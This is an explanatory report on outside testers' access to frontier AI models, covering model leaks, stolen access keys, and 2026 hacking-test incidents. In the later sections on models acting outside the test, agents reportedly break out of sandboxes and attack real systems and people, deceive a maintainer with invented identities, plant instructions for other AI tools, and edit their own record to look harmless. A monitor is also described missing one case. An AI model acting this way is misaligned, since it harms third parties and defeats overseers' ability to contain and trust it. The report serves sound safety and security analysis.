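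Deleting the altered model makes a disputed finding harder to check. If the developer later says the tester made a mistake, nobody can put new questions to that model. The tester could keep the training data and rebuild it, but only while the base model is available. OpenAI plans to withdraw the original GPT-5 from its developer interface on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep stable access to older models so that others can repeat their work. As a compromise, the developer could delete the altered model but keep the base model available to the tester for an agreed period, at some cost to itself.

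### Narrower arrangements and their cost

Hurel and colleagues, who rate write access as the riskiest kind of access, recommend "sandboxed" fine-tuning, meaning training in a closed environment, and environments from which nobody can export anything. A ban on exporting the altered model barely affects the tester, because the interface already keeps that model on the developer's servers. The tester loses much more if transcripts can't be exported either, because they then have to publish conclusions without holding the evidence and depend on the developer for any later check.

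A developer can also exclude certain subjects from the training data, cap the number of jobs or allow only standard training methods. Such limits reduce what a thief could do with the account, but they also let the developer partly decide what the test can find, which makes a reassuring result less informative. Even if a model fails to learn a dangerous skill after two short jobs, a determined attacker might still succeed on the twentieth.

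In the narrowest arrangement, the developer does the training itself. METR's review of gpt-oss shows how much control the developer keeps. METR received a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a fine-tuned o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. It could recommend only changes that concerned catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. It accepted five of the seven on bringing out more of the model's ability, but only two of the six that called for further tests.

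METR judged that OpenAI had met five of its six most urgent requests and partly met the sixth, which asked for clear criteria on when a model counts as "High". OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. During the approval process, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

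In an intermediate arrangement, the tester would write the examples and instructions, the developer would run the fine-tuning, and the tester would then question the altered model. The tester would still have to trust the developer to train the model properly, since inadequate training would make it look safer than it is. The tester could partly check this by including harmless but unusual facts in the training data and seeing whether the model had learned them. This would show whether the developer had skipped the training or cut it very short, but it would not detect every kind of inadequate training.

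The developer would also see the tester's data, and could use it to prepare later models for the same test. A government may be unwilling to share secret material about weapons with a company. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that dealt with a similar problem in testing without fine-tuning. UK AISI ran a biology test on an Anthropic model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden from both parties. Anthropic could see the test's code but not its questions and answers, and UK AISI could not see the weights. The test took under two hours, but fine-tuning needs far more computation, and Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large jobs.

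### Which outside testers have had fine-tuning access

Charnock and colleagues think fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities, but there is little public evidence that testers have used it on closed frontier models. No company in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey reported giving unscreened access. However, the survey has no answer from Anthropic, and the question did not cover access after release or fine-tuning with the safety checks left on.

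Accounts of particular tests describe other kinds of deep access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, UK AISI had helpful-only variants of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models, but not of GPT-5, when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received versions from several stages of development and configurations unavailable to the public.

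METR's review is the clearest documented case of an outside tester examining the results of dangerous fine-tuning on a closed model. OpenAI did the training, and METR read the transcripts. Ordinary customers have also fine-tuned closed models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, but through the public services. There are so few known cases of testers doing unscreened fine-tuning on a closed frontier model that the absence of a reported leak is weak evidence that the practice is safe.

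## Cases in which restricted models reached people who were not meant to have them

The public record of leaks from outside holders of AI models is longer than that of unscreened fine-tuning. Most of those holders were customers, contractors or academic researchers rather than vetted testers of dangerous capabilities. None of the cases below is confirmed to involve an outside tester leaking a model variant without safeguards, although one in April 2026 may have come close.

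### LLaMA and the early-access leaks of 2024

In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to outside researchers it had approved. Somebody soon put the whole model on BitTorrent, a network whose users copy files from one another's computers. The leak was public from the start, so nobody had to detect it. Meta could not undo it, because a file on BitTorrent has no central copy to delete. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors, made worse by inadequate protection.

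Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak that June, but Hurel and colleagues cite no specific harm from it. A month later, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The LLaMA leak is therefore good evidence that weights can escape from a group of approved researchers, but it is a poor guide to how bad an escape would be if the developer thought the model dangerous. It also has limited relevance to today's testers, who rarely if ever receive weights.

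Models leaked from two early-access programmes in 2024. One, belonging to the French developer Mistral, appeared in January on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leaked file, but Mistral could not recall the weights.

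In November a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, published a web page that let anyone make videos using their access. They did this to protest what they saw as unpaid work for the company. OpenAI suspended the early access within about three hours, which ended the leak because the model had stayed on its servers.

People with legitimate access deliberately caused the Mistral and Sora leaks, so better passwords would not have prevented them. Neither developer was holding its model back as too dangerous for the public.

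### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and around 40 additional organisations. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

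A handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos on the day it was announced, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. To find the model, the group reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI systems. The details apparently showed how Anthropic forms the web addresses of its models, which let the group guess the new one.

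The blogger Kyars (2026) traces the chain of events back to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool widely used by AI developers, which Mercor had confirmed affected it. The attack seems to have exposed Mercor's files, which helped outsiders find a model that they then accessed with a login from a second supplier. They did not have to break into Anthropic's own systems.

Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, the contractor's login probably gave access to more than its owner needed for any one job, and Anthropic was probably relying in part on secret addresses to limit access that it should have limited through permissions. Tom's Hardware gives a slightly different account, in which the contractor's worker got into Mythos first and then gave colleagues access. In that account, the weak point was an insider who shared access, and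 a developer would need different measures to stop such a person than to stop an outsider with a borrowed password.

#### What the group did and who noticed

The group used Mythos regularly for two weeks and proved it to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. The intruders reportedly avoided hacking tasks. The Next Web gives the group's stated motive as curiosity, while SiliconANGLE reports that it avoided offensive work to evade detection. The evidence that the use was harmless comes from the intruders themselves, and no outsider has published a check of what they asked the model to do.

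Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond that vendor or touched its own systems. It gave no indication that it had noticed the intruders before Bloomberg's report. Quiroz-Gutierrez, relying on Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. Anthropic could presumably end that access by cancelling the contractor's credentials, but it does not appear to have published the date it did so or any other findings of its investigation.

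None of these accounts establishes whether the group reached a version without safeguards. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, but a restricted model may still refuse many requests. For hacking, however, it may have differed little from a version without safeguards, because the partners needed a model that would look for flaws and show how an attacker could exploit them. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic added guardrails against cybersecurity use to the public version, Fable 5, in June. The April version may well have lacked those guardrails, but there is no similar reason to think it had lost its refusals on biological weapons.

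It is also unclear whether the contractor was the kind of outside tester at issue in the dispute over access. A firm that "evaluates Anthropic models" might test them for dangerous capabilities, or it might pay people to grade ordinary answers. Developers hire many more people for grading. A leak from a grading firm would be some evidence of how Anthropic manages its suppliers, but much weaker evidence about organisations such as METR or UK AISI.

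Hurel and colleagues report that one contractor of this second kind left a folder open to anyone online. It contained guidance for workers on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Business Insider found the folder in 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had misused it.

#### Later suspicions about Mythos

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the export controls. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the order to a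 method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that Anthropic had allegedly declined to fix. One unnamed source is weak evidence of a second breach, and nobody has linked the suspected breach to a tester.

The order showed how fast a developer can close a remote service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the government acted on a Friday and that Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer by Saturday evening. But *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that early testers including Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may explain why the older preview stayed available. To cut off a model completely, a developer has to account for every version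 that someone can still reach.

Access can also go to the wrong organisation without a leak. An article posted by Rep. Liccardo's office reports that Anthropic gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, then withdrew it after US officials became concerned. Anthropic and the government disagreed about who should have the model, and the company had done nothing improper to get it.

### A stolen key at METR

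The closest documented cases to a vetted tester losing control of its access keys are two incidents at METR, which reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss. METR (2026) calls both near-misses. METR places keys to public models in a middle category of sensitivity, which researchers can use fairly freely. A more sensitive category, kept behind internal barriers, covers keys that give access to unreleased models, hidden reasoning or models without their production safeguards.

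In March 2026 a METR researcher who had no access to the sensitive category was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a key to METR's general account for public models. The researcher had let an AI write most of the web application that controlled the agents, and a fault in the application silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got the key by asking one of the agents for it, then installed a way to get back in. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for words connected with AI agents.

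For three weeks the attacker ran public models on credits that the developer had given METR for free and that would otherwise have cost about $600,000. METR's explanation for not noticing sooner also applies to other testers. Its ordinary work uses enormous amounts of text, and its staff were used to error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. METR had no bill to keep its usage in check, and it could not set a spending limit on the kind of key involved. Heavy traffic may therefore stand out less on a tester's account than on an ordinary customer's, which makes such an account a better channel for distillation than its small number of users would suggest.

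When METR realised that no test explained the increase, it traced the key to the researcher's server, replaced the credentials there and told the developer. Its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond that key. The thief had used models that anyone can pay for, so no dangerous capability spread. The person who made the mistake held no sensitive keys, so the barriers had worked in that respect.

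They worked less well in the second incident. In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen elsewhere and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins. During the same period METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only results from less sensitive models, but some outputs from sensitive ones had got into it by mistake.

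An independent security researcher found the fault and reported it, and METR took the service down and paid a reward. The hackers had also probed the service in passing. METR believes they did not find the fault, because they would have had to exploit it, pick out the right transcripts and download them without causing a single error message. The fault exposed sensitive material to outsiders even though nobody had stolen a sensitive key.

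METR has since hired a security lead and plans to add a full-time security engineer. Advocates of access often point out that testing teams are small. This limits how many people can betray a developer's trust, but it may also mean that nobody's main job is to keep attackers out.

### Keys stolen through testing software

In October 2026 an intruder stole 29 keys that Comet used for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026), which bases its account on Comet's disclosure. Comet makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. Between 24 and 26 October the intruder used a key from an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but a flaw in Opik's settings let the intruder take the 29 keys.

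Opik can have one model grade another's answers, and to do so it stores a key to the grading model. The dashboard hides the key after the user saves it, but the software still sends it with every request. An intruder who could edit the settings probably replaced the AI provider's address with that of their own server and left the stored key in place, so Opik sent them the key. Comet has not described exactly what happened, but its fix is consistent with Brinsa's explanation, since users must now re-enter the key whenever they change the address.

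Comet learned of the theft from an AI provider that had noticed unusual activity. Comet then revoked the keys, removed the inactive account from every workspace and searched for other inactive accounts. It found no sign that the intruder had reached customers' data or keys. Brinsa does not report which models the stolen keys gave access to, and gives no indication that they included unreleased models or versions without safeguards.

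Comet supplies software and does not test frontier models, but a tester that uses a similar platform may leave a key on the supplier's servers, where neither the tester nor the developer controls the security. The forgotten account is also a real example of the access persistence that Hurel and colleagues warn about.

Thieves now look specifically for this kind of access. In the same month, an attacker planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, the tool connected with the earlier Mercor breach. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM accidentally published in May. The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. Developers downloaded the altered package about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen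 Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. These victims were ordinary developers, but a tester who had installed the package could have lost credentials in the same way.

### How much the record proves

The way each leak came to light limits what anyone can conclude from the record.

| Case | Who had been trusted with access | What got out | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
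| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Weights | The files appeared in public |
| Mistral, 2024 | An early customer | Weights of an older model | The files appeared in public |
| Sora, 2024 | Artists testing the service | Use of an unreleased model | The artists publicised it |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's employee | Use of a restricted model | The group told Bloomberg |
| METR, 2026 | An outside tester | A key to public models | METR noticed heavy use after three weeks |
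| Comet, 2026 | A software supplier | 29 keys | An AI provider noticed unusual activity |

In four of the six cases, the people who leaked the model or gained access to it disclosed this themselves. In the other two, the thieves drew attention by how they used the keys. A spy or a would-be terrorist would avoid both mistakes. Someone who stole a tester's password and asked a helpful-only model 20 careful questions a day might never appear in a list like this one. The Mythos group was willing to give journalists a demonstration, yet it had access for weeks before the public heard of it, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) points out.

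Lindner took this reasoning further and told Fortune that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China already had. That is a guess, since the forum's access does not prove that a capable state used the same route, though one probably could have.

Victims may also keep quiet about thefts they know of. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose little about incidents involving frontier models and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them publicly. METR published its account on 31 August, about five months after its key was stolen. Other testers may have had similar incidents and told only the developer, so the list probably omits an unknown number of leaks.

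The list could also make vetted testers look worse than they are, because most of the people on it had gone through much lighter checks, if any. A company with thousands of employees using a model is very different from a team of ten who each sign for their access. Leaks can also come from the developer. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of Mythos, and days later had accidentally published about 500,000 lines of its own source code. The company blamed human error for the release of the code.

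Known harm was slight in all six cases. However, the METR thief got only public models, Mistral's model was old, and Meta soon gave away a better model than LLaMA. Only Mythos had abilities that its developer considered too dangerous to release, and the people who got into it say they did not use those abilities. The cases therefore support the developers' first premise, that more holders mean more chances of loss, but they do not show how much harm would follow the loss of a helpful-only model.

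Calculating a leak rate would require the number of engagements that ended without incident, which developers do not publish. Only partial figures are available. Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, which normally run without the cyber safeguards of released models. This is a count of test runs, so it does not show how many outsiders had access.

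Even a clean record over 30 engagements would prove little. If *p* is now the chance of a leak per engagement, setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 engagements without a leak, *p* could still be as high as 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such engagements. The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every leak.

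## When the model itself acts outside the test

In every leak described so far, a person stole, shared or misplaced something. But in July and August 2026, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that during hacking tests, models had targeted real computers and real people unrelated to the tests. Nobody had stolen a password, and everyone involved had permission to use the model.

The model can act outside the test because a hacking test runs on two sets of machines. The model is tested as an agent, which means it is connected to tools that let it act over many steps. The developer's servers run the model and send its commands to the test environment's computers, which carry them out. A remote interface keeps the weights with the developer, but it doesn't control what the commands do once they are sent. The developer's classifiers would normally block many of these commands. Once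 the developer switches the classifiers off, the main barriers left are the model's training and the sandbox meant to confine the agent to the test environment.

A tester's access can also harm the public if the model itself acts outside the test. This isn't proliferation in the strict sense, because no unauthorised person gains the use of the model.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the July exercise compared a new cyber range with one the institute already used. Staff ran seven models on the two simulated networks, 122 times in total. With the cyber classifiers off, they gave the agents open internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems but not from the internet.

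In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates are only a rough guide to how often each model oversteps, because most of the 19 actions came from one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent.

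That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the task. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, sent harmful messages and files to real people, and planted instructions for other AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left behind accounts and messages that agents in later runs found and used. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that did this, using an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. The model also put attack code on a publicly accessible server, although the set-up did not work.

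The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but by then the agents had been at work for up to three days. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced the institute's timeline of the worst run, which covers 34.5 hours.

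UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The institute acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier. A busier or more trusting maintainer might have accepted the code.

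OpenAI learned of the incident on 3 August, six days after UK AISI detected it and one day before both published their accounts. During those six days, OpenAI could not have warned its other testers.

### The Irregular incidents

At Irregular, which builds hacking tests for several developers, models had internet access by mistake, although their prompts stated that they had none. In one test, the invented name of the target company happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the real website through a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for it. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July.

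Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the test simulated a malicious employee trying to reach a company's private data. Engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real company or website, but they missed this one. Models from several customers attacked the same site. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the developers whose models reached the internet from Irregular's tests.

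On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own tests had broken out of a sandbox and into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test transcripts. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs, all in Irregular's environment, in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh.

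| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into the company with the matching name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
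| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran, and used stolen credentials to enter a security firm's database | Reasoned that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped, although it carried on in most reruns of the episode |

Unlike the UK AISI incident, these cases did real damage and went unnoticed for much longer. The Opus 4.6 case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search missed a set of transcripts. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

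Both the outside tester and the developer contributed to these incidents. Irregular built the environment, while Anthropic supplied the prompt with the false statement about internet access, ran such tests regularly before releases, and had the transcripts. Anthropic wrote that either side could have caught the problem by checking the connection or reading the logs more thoroughly.

Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs thousands or more before a release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 runs is about 39%. This calculation uses the same formula as for losses among several testers, which assumes that runs are independent. At UK AISI they were not, because what one agent left behind helped the next. A single configuration error can also expose every run in a batch.

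Outsiders cannot check Irregular's figure because its post gives no total number of incidents and no dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". UK AISI, by contrast, named the models, counted the actions and published a technical report within a week of discovering the problem.

### Why the models overstepped

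Anthropic found in tests that the cyber classifiers of Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three of its main incidents, which happened without them. But those classifiers also block the writing of attack code, which is much of what a hacking test measures, so leaving them on would prevent such incidents largely by stopping the test itself.

Cutting off the internet would have been a less burdensome precaution. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred in a properly isolated environment. UK AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, and admitted that it had not reconsidered this choice quickly enough as models improved. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions at all, and thought attacks on real targets were to be expected without them.

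Badly designed tasks added to the pressure on agents to overstep. In some UK AISI runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. The prompt listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but it gave no rules for using the internet. Some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these flaws do not explain every case.

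UK AISI had no live monitoring of the test, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so nobody was watching closely enough to step in. Irregular says ordinary monitoring tools work poorly here because the logs of a hacking test are full of permitted attacks. A useful monitor has to know which targets are allowed. Anthropic has since built live monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

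The models' own judgement also failed. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, but after further experiments it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the UK AISI test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

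Newer models do not reliably behave better. In Anthropic's re-creation of a hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But UK AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

Outside experts disagree about what to emphasize. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said of the same events that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent such behaviour and still can't. Both points seem right, and both support UK AISI's current position (2026) that a test environment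 must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### What testers and developers changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. It had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests and that staff must now justify it case by case. UK AISI also began auditing records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the records contain close to four million messages.

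The pause lasted about two months, during which the institute could not run some of its most important tests. Tighter controls also have a lasting drawback, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. Irregular argues that some tests therefore need controlled internet access.

Anthropic also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices that it has since asked every organisation to adopt before testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

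- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.
- Before the test, the tester verifies the set-up, has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that the task is solvable.
- The prompt gives the limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet, rather than as claims that the internet is unavailable.
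- A live monitor that knows the limits ends any run that breaks them and alerts a person.

When a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the test. Anthropic had resumed external hacking tests under these rules by 31 August. It is preparing similar practices for customers of Mythos 5, which it supplies without cyber safeguards.

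OpenAI's promised review of requests for lowered safeguards also covers requests for internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly testers report incidents. In August, the company said it would carry out the review in "the coming weeks", but it does not appear to have published the outcome.

Independent checks have been slower than the changes. OpenAI has published METR's review of the Hugging Face incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to examine the four incidents in Irregular's environment. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. UK AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident. The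 Anthropic and UK AISI reviews do not appear to be public yet, nor does the white paper on safe testing that Irregular promised.

### The effect on the case against access

These incidents strengthen the developers' objection in one respect, because they show that a developer cannot assume a trusted and competent tester will contain a model. UK AISI is a government body with its own security team, and it still let an agent attack strangers for days. The models in Irregular's tests had their classifiers off but their safety training intact, which is the mildest form of removing safeguards. A helpful-only model might be harder to contain, because it may lack whatever led Anthropic's research model to stop.

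But the danger depends on what the agent can access as well as on which safeguards are missing. A helpful-only model that answers virology questions and has no tools cannot break into a website. None of the accounts mentions a tester fine-tuning the model. The incidents are therefore a good reason to refuse an agent open internet access, but a much weaker reason to refuse a tester a fine-tuning interface or a helpful-only model for written questions.

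Keeping the tests in-house would not remove the risk either. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from the company's own test, and Anthropic overlooked the intrusions in its own transcripts for months. Each run of a capable agent carries some risk, whoever conducts it. Outside testers add to that risk when they run extra tests or have weaker containment than the developer. Anthropic conceded that its big security effort in the spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It responded by setting conditions for outside testers and letting them continue, which suggests that it considers the risk manageable.

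How developers respond to such incidents will also affect how many of them become known. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A tester in that position risks losing access when it publishes a detailed account of its own failure. If developers did withdraw access in response, other testers would have good reason to disclose as little as Irregular did.

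## How vetting, remote interfaces and logging are meant to contain the risk

Most of the measures that advocates of access propose aim at people rather than models, and they come from ordinary computer security. A developer checks who gets in, gives them no more than the job needs, watches what they do and closes the account when they finish. Hurel and colleagues match such measures to seven of the eight dangers in their RUSI paper. These are the main entries in their table:

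| Risk | Technical measures | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Secure enclaves, environments that block exports, watermarked outputs | Session logs, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Interfaces limited to the agreed task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging answers for distillation |
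| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Time-limited access | Responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access based on clearance or scope | Vetting of testers | Duty to report dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, tools that block data leaks | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys, narrow permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Breach notice, security assessment before access |
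| Access persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular checks, termination checklists | End dates, search for dormant accounts |

The missing danger is model manipulation, which matters little for a fine-tuning interface because the public model stays unchanged.

Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for every technical measure. Developers and testers share responsibility for the contract terms and nearly all the procedures, and no measure falls to testers alone. This division underestimates how much security depends on testers. The thief who stole from METR in March 2026 found the key on a server that a METR researcher had rented privately, and no developer could have secured that server.

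### Vetting and small named teams

Vetting keeps out people who should not have access, such as those who pose as security researchers to distill the model. The developer checks who the testers are and who employs them, then opens the account only to named individuals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models. It covers only cybersecurity, so biology testers need a separate arrangement.

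Testers also restrict access among their own staff. METR (2026) said in February that it checks backgrounds and references when hiring, and that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it prompts or see its answers. Staff refer to the model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which one it is. Their training also covers less obvious leaks. For example, if a researcher tells a friend that METR has no access to a model, the friend could take the next refusal to answer as a sign that it does have access.

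These barriers limited the damage from the theft in March. But vetting does little to prevent honest mistakes, such as the one that exposed METR's database in May. Background checks also cannot reliably identify someone who will later leak on principle, as the artists with access to Sora did.

A small closed team also has fewer people to check its work. METR makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code for each evaluation, which colleagues outside the evaluation can't open to check for errors. Vetting also takes time, and some testers get less than a week with a model before its release. A team on that schedule would have to work without a virologist who took two weeks to clear.

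### Remote interfaces that keep the weights in place

A remote interface prevents anyone from copying the weights, the most dangerous route to proliferation, unless they can break into the developer's systems. Other routes remain open because the tester still receives the model's answers. The developer can narrow them by offering only the functions that the agreed test needs. A virology exam, for example, needs only text input and output, so the developer can withhold word probabilities, which could reveal the model's design, and tools that the model could use to attack a website.

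The tester also has to trust that the remote interface connects to the right model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a developer could have testers examine one version of a model and then sell another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how it works, and think cryptography may one day prove that the tested and released versions match. A safeguard-free variant makes this harder because it deliberately differs from the released model, and the tester needs to know that only the safeguards differ.

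### Hardware keys, narrow permissions and expiry

A hardware key is a small device that a person plugs in or taps to log in. It holds a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing that a thief can reuse. METR's central identity service accepts only this kind of login, so a stolen password would not be enough to log in. Most of METR's systems also block devices that it has not approved in advance.

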